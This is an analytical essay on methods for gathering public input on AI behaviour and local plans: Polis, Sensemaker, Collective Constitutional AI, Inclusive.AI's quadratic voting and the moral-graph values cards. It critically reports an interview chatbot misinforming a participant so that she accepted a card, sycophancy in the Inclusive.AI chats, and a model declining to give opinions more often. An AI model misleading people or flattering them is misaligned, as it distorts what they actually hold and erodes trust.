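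They also gave a language model some of a participant's votes and asked it to predict another vote. Its probabilities were close to correct. For example, when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time. Such predictions might fill the gaps in the table better than average votes do. But they could misrepresent people with unusual combinations of views, and an organiser might be tempted to simulate the public instead of asking it. The researchers reject that use on ethical and performance grounds. When they asked Claude for its own votes on the statements, these were closer to those of the more socially progressive group. Claude also passed less often than that group did, even though it has no experience of living in Bowling Green.

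Small and colleagues propose catching errors and slant in summaries by showing each group a short summary of its views and asking for corrections. They also suggest having a language model rate how well a summary represents each comment, so that a human editor can look at the comments with the lowest ratings. In the DeliberationBank results, general-purpose models' scores agreed only weakly with people's, so these ratings would probably need checking too, and asking the participants seems more reliable.

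The Polis team had usually advised moderators to remove duplicate statements, but in 2023 they argued that moderators should remove only abusive ones. Small changes in wording can affect how people vote, and moderators may prefer the phrasing of people like themselves. But keeping every version gives topics with many similar statements more influence on the map. In the six-person table, three of the four statements are about the same dispute, which is why that dispute determines the first coordinate. Someone could exploit this by submitting many versions of a divisive statement. Small and colleagues suggest giving less weight to statements that resemble many others. The software would still need a way to distinguish a statement from its negation, because they found that a standard numerical representation of text made the two look almost identical.

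Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has since built Sensemaker, which uses Google's Gemini models to write the kind of report that took people dozens of hours. According to Jigsaw's *sensemaking-tools*, the software identifies topics and subtopics, sorts each statement into one or more of them, and then uses the statements and votes to summarise where people agree and disagree. Tools that use only free text, such as Talk to the City, have no votes to show how much support an idea has.

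Sensemaker's first large public consultation was also in Bowling Green. Residents of the city and the surrounding county used Polis to propose and vote on ideas for the next 25 years. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* gives the dates as 14 February to 17 March 2025. The results website, *We Asked. You answered*, lists 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. The average participant voted on 131 of the 3,940 ideas, which left about 97% of the table of votes empty.

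Moderators also removed more than a third of residents' submissions. A week before the end, Horowitz (2025), in *BG 2050*, reported that moderation had reduced about 5,500 submissions to nearly 3,500, mainly by removing repeated ideas. The Polis team had recommended the opposite two years earlier. The organisers had a reason to cut, because each statement would have received fewer votes if all 5,500 had stayed. But when a moderator treated two different statements as the same, Sensemaker could not recover the distinction between them.

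According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), Sensemaker organised the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that the tool saved 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan. Google is promoting its own product, and neither figure measures whether the summaries were accurate. An evaluation could test accuracy by comparing a sample of the report's sentences with the votes they are based on.

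The county's leader, Doug Gorman, was pleased by how much residents agreed on. He told Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% positive feedback. That figure covers only people who chose to take part and voted on the idea, so it may not reflect the county as a whole. Turnout was still high, equal to about a tenth of the city's population. A national successor, We the People, addressed self-selection by choosing its participants. PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide* describes a sample of around 2,500 Americans from every congressional district, chosen at random and balanced by age, race, party and education.

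### What selection by consensus drops

A county can publish both the ideas that divided its residents and the ones they agreed on, but if the result has to be a single text, someone must decide which statements to leave out. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project faced this choice in 2023, when they used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they replaced the company's list with one from the public.

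They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had already heard of generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly worded to understand, which left 275 statements. For example, the moderators rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a new constitution could not give the chatbot that ability.

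Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, which means about 85% agreement in each group. They matched the constitution's length so that the training would work and the two models would be comparable, not because they had judged how much agreement a rule ought to have. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles.

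With a median score of 0.70, more than half of the statements failed to meet this demanding standard. One of the paper's charts gives the groups 708 and 386 members. Those figures add up to more than the number of participants, but one group was clearly much larger than the other. With groups of those sizes, a statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group would score 0.70 and fall short, despite 89% support overall.

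Two of the statements that failed because the groups disagreed were direct opposites: that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and that it should put liberty and personal responsibility ahead of the group's welfare. Huang, Liao and colleagues had written both as examples to start the conversation, and had labelled them as potentially controversial. The constitution includes neither statement, nor any principle for handling the conflict between them. Huang, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. The chatbot's training therefore still has to settle the disagreement in practice, because users will ask about issues such as compulsory vaccination and gun control.

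The researchers can fairly reply that there was little disagreement to lose. Their measure of polarisation runs from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when agreement and disagreement are evenly split. The median was 0.25, equivalent to 87.5% for and 12.5% against if nobody passes. But general principles are easy to agree with. The final list includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable", and people with opposite views on liberty could vote for both. Huang, Liao and colleagues note that participants might agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They suggest also asking people to judge particular cases, which would show more of these differences.

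Under group-aware consensus, the smaller group could block a principle that the larger group wanted, which it could not do under ordinary majority voting. But it could not get a principle of its own into the constitution unless the larger group also agreed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore only partly right to call the process a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose govern everyone.

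Compared with a model trained in the same way on Anthropic's constitution, the public model had lower scores for social bias in all nine categories tested and did about equally well on language and mathematics. However, its answers to opinion survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the impartiality principles that participants had agreed on.

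Huang, Liao and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and using the more popular ones more often in training. That would give the two opposing statements some influence, but it would also train the model on contradictory instructions. A simpler addition would be to publish the rejected statements with each group's votes, so that readers of the constitution can see which questions it leaves open.

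## Inclusive.AI: discussion and quadratic voting on how AI should behave

Inclusive.AI is a research platform that tries to record how much participants care, whereas a Polis vote counts the same whether the participant hardly cares or has a livelihood at stake. Participants discuss the issue with a chatbot, then with each other, and then vote by dividing tokens among the options on a ballot.

The platform came out of Democratic Inputs to AI, a grant programme for public input that OpenAI announced in May 2023. OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and gave ten teams $100,000 each. According to *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024), the call asked for methods that could work online and at scale, with at least 500 people per experiment. Inclusive.AI's main experiment had fewer than 200 participants, but it recruited blind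 people in the United States and people in the Global South, groups that technology companies seldom consult. The University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* lists the project's target groups as teenagers, people with disabilities, people of colour and people from the Global South.

In *Inclusive.AI*, the team's first report, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues give an example of why this matters. Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, who describe what the camera shows. The app added an AI feature, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that would not describe people in pictures. Nobody had consulted the users, and many of them protested. Such a complaint would barely show up in a survey of the general public because few people need the feature, even though those who do may need it every day.

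### A chat, a forum and a vote

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) later reported the main experiment in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*. The experiment began with a picture that DALL-E had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". The prompt doesn't specify either person's gender, and image generators tend to show a female nurse and a male CEO. A chatbot asked each participant whether they would want a different picture. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe", and the chatbot then asked follow-up questions to find out what they meant.

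Participants then joined an online forum. Anyone who didn't know what to say could choose from a list of topics that the researchers had prepared after a pilot with 56 people. Moats and Ganguly describe a chatbot that moderated the group discussions, but Sharma and colleagues mention AI moderation only as a possible improvement.

People's remarks to the chatbot were more scattered than those in the forum, which produced more considered answers and more disagreement. The researchers suggest that this difference may be due to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. If so, the chat is useful for drawing out a person's own view but a poor substitute for deliberation, because an agreeable chatbot won't raise the objections that another participant would. Even the forum had limited influence on votes. In interviews afterwards, participants said it had helped them understand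 other people, but many had still voted according to their own preferences.

The ballot had four options for the future of the model:

1. Use the current model as it is.
2. Use additional information about the user.
3. Track and apply the user's preferences.
4. Add specific flags or tags to requests.

### What the DAO adds

The vote used technology for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that makes decisions through programs on a blockchain, a record that many computers hold jointly so that no single owner can secretly change it. These programs, called smart contracts, can also carry out decisions. For example, if members vote to pay a contractor, the program can release the money without a treasurer. Members vote with tokens, and in many DAOs members with more tokens have more votes.

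Inclusive.AI's participants did not need to know much about blockchains to vote. They signed in by email, and a login service created a digital wallet for each of them. A smart contract then put voting tokens in the wallet. After dividing their tokens among the options, participants signed their vote digitally and sent it to Snapshot, a voting service that many DAOs use.

The main benefit is that outsiders can check the votes without learning the voters' names. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, a 2025 study with the same platform, Sharma, Potter and colleagues claim that auditors could also see which arguments led to a decision. But their diagram of the system shows the chats and forum posts going to an ordinary database, separate from the blockchain. The blockchain therefore lets outsiders trace the result back to individual votes but holds no record of the reasons behind them.

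The technology also gave participants no power over DALL-E, because a smart contract can pay out money it holds but can't retrain a model on OpenAI's computers. For a purely advisory consultation, an ordinary website that publishes a list of anonymous votes would be about as transparent.

### How quadratic voting works

Under quadratic voting, casting v votes for an option costs v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each extra vote costs more than the one before, and the tenth alone costs 19 credits.

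The square makes people's votes reflect how much they care. Suppose a voter values each vote for an option at b, and values each credit at c because she could use it on something else. Her net benefit from v votes is

bv − cv²,

which is highest at v = b/(2c). A voter who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. If every vote cost one credit, her net benefit would be (b − c)v, and she would do best to spend either everything or nothing.

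Suppose ten residents have 100 credits each and can choose between A, a plain road charge, and B, a charge with an exemption for disabled drivers. Seven residents mildly prefer A and spend 16 credits each. The other three can't get to the hospital without a car, and each spends all 100 credits on B.

| Rule | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 7 | 3 | A |
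| Quadratic voting | 7 × √16 = 28 | 3 × √100 = 30 | B |
| Weighted voting (one credit, one vote) | 7 × 16 = 112 | 3 × 100 = 300 | B |

Quadratic voting helps a minority with strong feelings more than one person, one vote does, but less than weighted voting does. The experiment compared quadratic voting only with weighted voting.

The example also assumes that the seven have a reason to save their other 84 credits, such as a later vote on bus fares. If the road charge is the only question, leftover credits are worthless and c is 0. The seven may as well each spend all 100 credits on A, which then wins by 70 votes to 30. Inclusive.AI's participants voted on a single proposal, so they had nothing to save for. Their tokens could show one part of *intensity*, how strongly they preferred one option to the others, but not how much they cared about AI images compared with anything else.

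The experiment also varied how many tokens people had. In some groups, 20% of the participants received 80% of the tokens, to represent the influence of early adopters. If the ten residents shared 1,000 credits in this way, two of them would have 400 each and the other eight would have 25 each. The two would have 16 times as many credits as each of the others, but only four times as many votes, because √400 is 20 and √25 is 5. Together they would have 40 votes, the same as the other eight combined. Under weighted voting, they would outvote the others by 800 to 200.

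The square root also gives voters a reason to cheat. If one of the two secretly split her 400 credits among 16 accounts, each account would have five votes, giving her 80 instead of 20. Sharma and colleagues suggest checking identity documents or biometric data, but this would reduce the anonymity that makes a DAO attractive. Voters could also pay other people to vote for their option, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge in the first report that this is hard to stop.

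Organisers who use Snapshot should also check how it calculates the totals it displays. The 2026 paper gives the basic rule, under which four tokens provide two votes, but not the rest of the calculation. Quadratic funding, a related method of sharing out grants, squares the sum of the square roots. In the example above, this would turn 28 and 30 into 784 and 900, and B's share would rise from 52% to 53%. Squaring never changes the winner, but it makes leads look larger, which matters to anyone who wants to know each option's share of support.

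### The experiment with 177 people

The first round had 102 participants from countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second had 75 blind people in the United States. The platform assigned participants at random to quadratic or "ranked" voting, with either equal tokens or the 20/80 split. People in the "ranked" groups divided their tokens as in the weighted rule above instead of putting the options in order, so the table calls this method weighted voting. The table shows the average percentage of their tokens that participants gave to each option.

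| Round and voting method | Tokens | People | Current model | User information | User preferences | Flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, quadratic | Equal | 26 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 |
| 1, quadratic | 20/80 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 |
| 1, weighted | Equal | 27 | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 |
| 1, weighted | 20/80 | 25 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 |
| 2, quadratic | Equal | 20 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| 2, quadratic | 20/80 | 19 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 |
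| 2, weighted | Equal | 18 | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| 2, weighted | 20/80 | 18 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 |

In the first round, applying the user's preferences had the highest average in all four groups. In the second round, flags or tags came first in three of the four groups. These averages count every participant equally, so they don't show which option won in the groups where some people had many more tokens.

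Sharma and colleagues tested whether the voting method affected the four averages taken together. In the first round, the p-value was 0.022, meaning differences this large would occur only about 2% of the time if the method had no effect. The clearest difference was in support for using additional user information, which was 11 percentage points lower under quadratic voting. In the second round, the p-value was 0.37, which is not good evidence of an effect.

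Even the first-round result is fragile, because the p-value rose to 0.107 when the researchers allowed the effect of the voting method to depend on how the tokens were distributed. The averages in each row should also add up to 100%, but the first-round rows add up to only 84–93%, and the shortfall is larger under quadratic voting. Some participants may have left tokens unused or not voted at all. If so, the test may have partly detected differences in how many tokens people used, not only in which options they preferred.

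Most of the other findings are participants' ratings of the process on five-point scales. They rated quadratic voting 0.39 points higher than weighted voting for fairness (p = 0.037), but 0.22 points lower for participatory democracy (p = 0.044) and 0.20 points lower for civil liberties (p = 0.022). The last two measures come from Varieties of Democracy, a project that assesses how democratic each country is. It is hard to know what participants had in mind when they rated a vote about DALL-E for civil liberties, and harder still for "judicial constraints on the executive", which they were also asked to rate.

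The researchers prefer quadratic voting with equal tokens. When participants rated how meaningful the voting method was for including their voice, the effect of quadratic voting was 0.62 points more favourable with equal tokens than with the 20/80 split (p = 0.003). This is odd because quadratic voting should matter most to people with few tokens, whose disadvantage it reduces from 16:1 to 4:1. Perhaps these participants were unhappy about the unequal shares under any formula, or did not realise how much the square root helped them.

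### How reliable the findings are

Each group had only 18 to 27 people, so one or two unusual participants could noticeably change its average. Participants also gave 23 ratings of the process, so about one would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 even if the voting method affected none of them. A strict correction divides 0.05 by 23, which lowers the threshold to about 0.002. None of the reported effects of quadratic voting on the ratings would meet that threshold, although the 0.62-point result comes close.

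Some of the results for equal tokens would pass. With equal tokens, participants rated the distribution of voting power 0.97 points less likely to lead to unexpected outcomes, and they rated the process 0.28 points higher for electoral democracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people like equal voting power than that they like quadratic voting. OpenAI reported both as findings, writing that people saw methods as more democratic and fair when they showed how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say. Its summary did not include the measures on which quadratic voting scored lower.

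Several details in the 2026 paper also need correction or explanation. Sharma and colleagues call the effect of the token split in the second round significant, although its p-value is 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They write that equal tokens made the process seem more decisive and better at maintaining order, but both coefficients are negative, which would normally mean the opposite. Their result for quadratic voting and maintaining order has the same problem. They may have reversed the scale for these questions, but they don't say so.

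The description of the participants is inconsistent too. The introduction describes them as 177 US internet users, although 102 of them took part in the Global South round. The percentages for age, gender and ethnicity are identical to those in the first report, which had 183 participants, and they fit a total of 184 better than either 177 or 183. The percentages for one satisfaction question add up to 104.5%. These may be small editing mistakes. The researchers have shared their data, so someone else could rerun the analysis.

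More seriously, two of the paper's conclusions go beyond what the experiment tested. Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. But no group used one person, one vote, and every participant was supposed to belong to an underserved group, so the experiment had no outside majority for them to influence. The researchers also conclude that the process can make people more satisfied than decisions by a few companies. Participants enjoyed it, with an average score of 6.23 out of 7, but the experiment had no comparison group that was simply told what a company had decided.

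### What four options leave out

The ballot left out much of what participants said in the discussions. Participants in both rounds often accepted a female nurse as realistic, and one American pointed out that 86% of nurses are women. But many wanted DALL-E to produce several pictures so that the user could choose. This would satisfy both people who want a typical picture and people who want a less stereotyped one, but it was not among the four options. Sharma and colleagues say they derived the options from the discussions but do not describe how they chose them.

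Other views disappeared because the ballot did not cover them. Some participants in the Global South thought the nurse was standing too close to the CEO, and that this would look normal only if the CEO were a patient. They raised this in the open discussion, but researchers interested only in gender might have missed it. OpenAI cannot infer from a preference for "flags or tags" how people should stand in a picture.

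The ballot also didn't record the conditions on which people would support an option. Two of the options involved using information about the user, and some participants worried that this would invade their privacy or show them only people like themselves. Someone might accept the third option if DALL-E remembered only the preferences she had typed in, but not if it guessed them from her behaviour. She would have to vote without knowing which version she was supporting. In the terms used for the road charge, the vote measured *proportion* but lost *depth* and part of the *range*.

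A simple improvement would be to let participants check the draft options against the discussion and add any missing ones. The platform could also ask for a short reason with each vote and publish the most common reasons and conditions next to the totals. More options would take longer to read, but four is a small number given how many different ideas participants raised.

### A second vote, about a political debate

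The 2025 study used the platform for a more divisive subject, a six-minute clip from a 2020 US presidential debate. The researchers first interviewed ten people with experience in journalism and media. These interviewees helped set the criteria for choosing a video, then commented on ChatGPT's description of one. They thought the description was factually accurate but missed the drama of the debate, such as the speakers' tone and personal attacks.

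Then 114 US residents discussed an AI description of the clip and voted on four options: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions. As before, Sharma and colleagues assigned them to four groups, this time with 27 to 30 people each. In every group, providing more specific facts received the most tokens on average (33–43%), followed by analysing emotions (24–31%).

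The paper reports no test of the abstract's claim that voting methods significantly influenced the outcome, and the order of the top two options was the same throughout. The abstract's contrast between journalists, who emphasised emotion, and a public that preferred emotional neutrality is too simple. Participants raised the speakers' emotions in both the chat and the forum, then gave the emotions option more than a quarter of their tokens. Facts and emotions were competing options on the ballot, although a good description of a debate could include both.

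Republicans were less likely than Democrats to support more specific facts and more likely to support user feedback, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.084 and p = 0.054). Participants with equal tokens rated the process 0.81 points higher for political equality (p < 0.001), a much clearer result that fits the earlier experiment. Quadratic voting with equal tokens again did well, this time in reassuring people that the distribution of power would not lead to unexpected results.

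### Who has to act on the result

Moats and Ganguly studied the ten projects in OpenAI's programme and spoke or wrote to members of about half the teams. They criticise the programme for, among other things, assuming that the goal was to extract abstract principles for a single general-purpose model. Such principles can hide disagreement, as the public constitution in the previous section did with liberty and the common good. This criticism applies less to Inclusive.AI because it started with a particular picture. But an engineer still couldn't tell from "track and apply user preferences" what the next picture of a nurse should look like.

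One alternative is to work with specific cases instead of principles, as a University of Washington team in the same programme did. In Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, Sharma suggests that users could challenge an AI's response and propose improvements. The 2026 paper describes a button that would open a discussion and a vote on the disputed answer. This would keep the debate concrete, but people can't vote on every answer that somebody dislikes. Someone would still have to decide how a vote about one picture should apply to millions of others.

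Moats and Ganguly also ask whether people who distrust AI would take part in a discussion led by a chatbot. The 2026 experiment can't show whether they would, because the researchers sought people who already used generative AI, and about half of the participants used it almost every day. OpenAI noted that the people some of its teams recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism correlated with support for how AI models behave. An organiser who wants to hear from sceptics probably has to offer them a human moderator and a way to take part offline.

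The more serious objection is that no developer has to do what participants decide. In January 2024, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for using public input and run pilots with the prototypes from the grant programme. The announcement did not commit the company to following the Inclusive.AI vote, and the 2026 paper reports no change to DALL-E as a result of the vote. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did at least train a research model on the principles they collected.

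Participants had expected more. On average they gave 6.14 out of 7 to the statement that their contributions would be used appropriately in the final design. Some were less confident, including one blind participant who thought commercial pressure or lack of time might prevent developers from doing "the right thing". Participants in the study on the political debate had similar doubts, and that paper recommends government guidelines and audits to ensure that developers implement the results.

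There are good reasons not to make a vote like this binding. The researchers recruited participants for the 2026 experiment through personal contacts, Facebook and direct messages, so the 177 participants had no mandate to decide what everyone else's pictures should look like. A single binding vote would also be hard to reconcile with people's changing opinions. Several of OpenAI's teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, and in another project in the programme, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to the policy they were writing.

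A company can still take on obligations without promising to follow the participants' vote. Before the discussion begins, it could announce which decisions are open and when it will respond. Afterwards, it could publish what it changed and explain why it rejected the other proposals. A public record of the votes would prevent the company from misreporting what participants chose.

Moats and Ganguly go further and argue that public participation should not be left to AI companies alone. They point to Ubuntu-AI, another project in the programme, whose team worked with African artists on a separate image generator. The artists would consent to the use of their work, and the system would trace each generated picture back to the artists it drew on, so they could be credited or paid. This approach gives people more say over a small system, but it doesn't help a blind person who relies on an app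 that uses OpenAI's models.

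## Values cards and the moral graph: recording the values behind opinions

A participant in Inclusive.AI could give all her tokens to one option without anyone learning why she preferred it. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group, starts by asking people for their reasons. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method in which a chatbot interviews people about a hard question and records what matters to them on "values cards". Participants then judge which values are wiser than others, and their judgements link the cards into a "moral graph". OpenAI funded the first version through the same grant programme as Inclusive.AI, also to help decide how a chatbot should behave. The method could be useful more widely, because people who disagree about what to do sometimes care about the same things.

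### From an opinion to a card

People often name their values with a single word, such as "honesty", or a slogan, which Klingefjord and colleagues consider too vague to guide behaviour. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use to make choices, leaving out any that are only a means to something else. In their example, someone choosing a restaurant for a meal with a dear friend wants it to be open and to be intimate. Only the intimacy is a value, because it is part of what she cherishes about the friendship.

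A values card has a title, a short summary and a list of what a person pays attention to when acting on the value. The paper gives three cards for honesty that a vote for "honesty" would not distinguish. The first is about the limits of one's evidence, the second about wording that a listener could misunderstand, and the third about whether one's words feel authentic.

In the trial, each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to get a 10-year-old to behave and do his homework, or someone asks which weapons the rioters used on 6 January 2021. Participants wrote what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and a chatbot based on GPT-4 asked them follow-up questions. If someone gave a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects, ask for a story from the person's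 own life, or ask about somebody they admire. The chatbot then wrote a card, and the person could ask for changes. The researchers report that 97% of the 500 participants ended up with a card.

### Merging similar cards

Before a participant sees her card, the software checks whether an existing one means the same thing. It finds the cards with the most similar lists, and a language model decides whether any of them matches. The main test is whether people following the two lists would pay attention to exactly the same things. If a card matches, the participant sees it instead of her own and says how well it represents her. Otherwise, the software adds her card to the collection.

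The trial ended with 85 cards, each representing almost six people on average. When the researchers asked participants about the merged cards afterwards, 95% felt well represented, but someone who sees only the shared card during the interview can't tell which details of her own card it leaves out. On the road charge, one resident might want people who can't board a bus to be able to reach a hospital, and another might want the same for people who can't afford the fee. The rule should keep their cards apart because the two groups need different exemptions, but the language model that applies the rule could still merge them. A simple safeguard would be to show people both cards and let them refuse the merger.

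### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord and colleagues don't want to average people's values or pick the most popular ones, because either method would discard what some people have learned from experience. They call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The first might clarify what was important about the second, or balance it with another concern.

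Participants would find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, the narrator relied on discipline and routines but felt exhausted, then became absorbed in astronomy and realised that curiosity worked better. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. If a majority say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value's card to the second's.

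They define the moral graph as

G = (S, C, U, V, E),

where S is the set of scenarios, such as the homework question, and C is the set of contexts, such as "When advising someone in distress". U is the set of participants, V the set of cards and E the set of arrows. Each arrow applies only in its own context. Curiosity may be wiser than discipline when a child lacks motivation, but not when he is about to run into the road.

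An invented example with four cards and ten judgements shows how the ranking works. The context is a child's lack of motivation. The card "Finding the Obstacle" means looking for whatever makes homework hard for the child, such as an undiagnosed reading problem.

| Story | Wiser | Not wiser | Not sure | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity | 3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
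| From Clear Rules to Igniting Curiosity | 3 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| From Igniting Curiosity to Finding the Obstacle | 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| From Clear Rules to Finding the Obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

Igniting Curiosity has six favourable judgements and Finding the Obstacle has two, so curiosity would win a direct count. The researchers instead use PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. Each card passes its score along its arrows, and a card with no outgoing arrow shares its score equally among all the cards. With the usual settings and N cards,

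score = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (the scores a card receives).

Finding the Obstacle scores 0.41, Igniting Curiosity 0.34 and the other two 0.125 each. The parents who preferred Igniting Curiosity indirectly supported Finding the Obstacle, which others considered even wiser, although most of those parents never read a story about it.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design post from August 2023, defends this kind of indirect vote. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers, then Alice has a reason to trust Betty's judgement about Carla's value. The post also acknowledges a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy, and proposes a setting that controls how far indirect votes count.

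Indirect votes can give a few people a lot of influence. In the example, only two parents compared curiosity with finding the obstacle. If either had said no, there would be no arrow and curiosity would come first. The real trial required more votes for each arrow, but not a large number. With three stories each, 500 people could make at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows in the final graph.

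### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers found participants through Prolific, an online service that recruits people for studies. The sample was representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants.

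To test whether people accepted the ranking, the researchers showed each person their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. In response, 89% said their card was in a fair position. An appendix to the paper describes the same 89% as people who endorsed the wiser card over their own, which is a much stronger claim, because someone can think the ranking is fair and still prefer their own value.

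The paper says that values converged across the political spectrum, but it does not report how often Republicans and Democrats endorsed the same card. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, says that the two sides proposed slightly different values but in "many instances" agreed that a third value was wiser than either. The researchers looked for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had chosen different cards and both judged the same third card to be wiser than their own. This is a weak test of agreement between parties because it requires only one person from each. If 20 Republicans and 20 Democrats voted on related cards, there would be 400 pairs in which to find an instance. A better measure would be the share of each party that agreed with each arrow.

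Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis conversations with 300 people each, one about rules for a chatbot and one about the abortion question. Participants rated the moral graph process higher on every relevant question. But a personal interview is very different from voting on a list of statements, so some of the advantage may come from the attention people received rather than from the graph.

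The most interesting result for minority views comes from 60 conversations, identified by a language model, with people who had had or considered an abortion. The most common of their 20 values, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the conversations (22%). As more judgements came in, this card rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The Institute had hoped for this, because people often understand the situations that affect them better than the majority does. However, this is only one card on one question, and more than three-quarters of these conversations led to other values.

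### A participant who objected to her card

One interview, printed in full in the paper, shows how a chatbot can change the meaning of a person's answer. In response to the abortion question, the participant wrote that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. The chatbot asked about her own life. She said that when she thought she was pregnant in college, she would have had an abortion, but her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. After several more questions, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

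She agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that her card would not guide conversations with all users. When it asked whether she was satisfied, she said no. It then told her the process was about how ChatGPT should interact with her specifically. She accepted the card on that basis, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

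The chatbot's assurance was wrong. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report, the goal was a single model for Republicans, Democrats and people across cultures, so she had accepted the card after being misinformed about its purpose. The transcript shows no new version after her objection, and the card includes neither her condition nor her opposition to abortion. Her condition is partly met because the original question comes from a Christian girl, but the researchers also want cards to apply in new situations, where the user may have a different religion.

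Klingefjord and colleagues consider the interview a success, writing that it identified what the participant pays attention to and that the card was substantially less ideological than her first answer. The highest-ranked card in the religious part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", was even further from that answer because it emphasised personal conscience. She was probably counted among the 60 people with relevant experience, but an official who read only the winning card would not know that she considered abortion murder.

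The design post warned that the chatbot might "lead the witness" by giving people cards that don't represent their position. But it also makes some reinterpretation part of the method. If someone expresses a "bad value" such as white supremacy, the chatbot should look for a more relatable motive that the person can endorse, such as protecting their community. This may be reasonable for finding good principles for a chatbot, but it would seriously distort a public consultation, because officials need to know what people actually want, even if it is objectionable.

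Some evidence suggests that participants did not feel misrepresented. The researchers had a language model rate how ideological each person's first answer was, and found no relation between this rating and how well people felt their recorded values expressed what they cared about. But people may be happy with a sympathetic account of their motives even if it omits their conclusion. Publishing each person's first answer and any objections they made alongside the card would let readers see what the interview had changed.

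### What the graph leaves out

A card keeps much more *depth* than a vote, and the researchers can trace each winning card back to the interviews behind it. *Proportion* is harder to see because a card gets one place in the graph whether one person or 50 people share it, and a high PageRank score doesn't mean the value is widely held. The interview also doesn't measure *intensity*.

The graph leaves out disagreement too. The researchers omit an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, and they ignore arrows that form a cycle, in which A is wiser than B, B than C, and C than A. The first report says they dropped only two of 71 possible arrows because people disagreed about the direction, and the paper puts unresolved conflicts at about 4%. However, a missing arrow may only mean that nobody compared the two cards. The 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, and GPT-4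 chose which ones to use in the stories.

GPT-4 also wrote the stories, and the astronomy story makes a persuasive case for curiosity. A reverse story could describe someone who abandons one hobby after another until discipline helps her finish something. If participants accepted both, their answers would show that the stories were persuasive but little about which value is wiser. The small number of cycles is weaker evidence of agreement if people mostly read stories in one direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the results and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing half of the participants the reverse story would help to measure that effect.

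Even a perfect version of the method would not suit every decision. According to the design post, the method assumes a solution everyone can accept, and people should not use it to decide who wins and who loses. The road charge is partly that kind of decision. People could agree on the value of protecting those who depend on their cars and still disagree about how much everyone else should pay.

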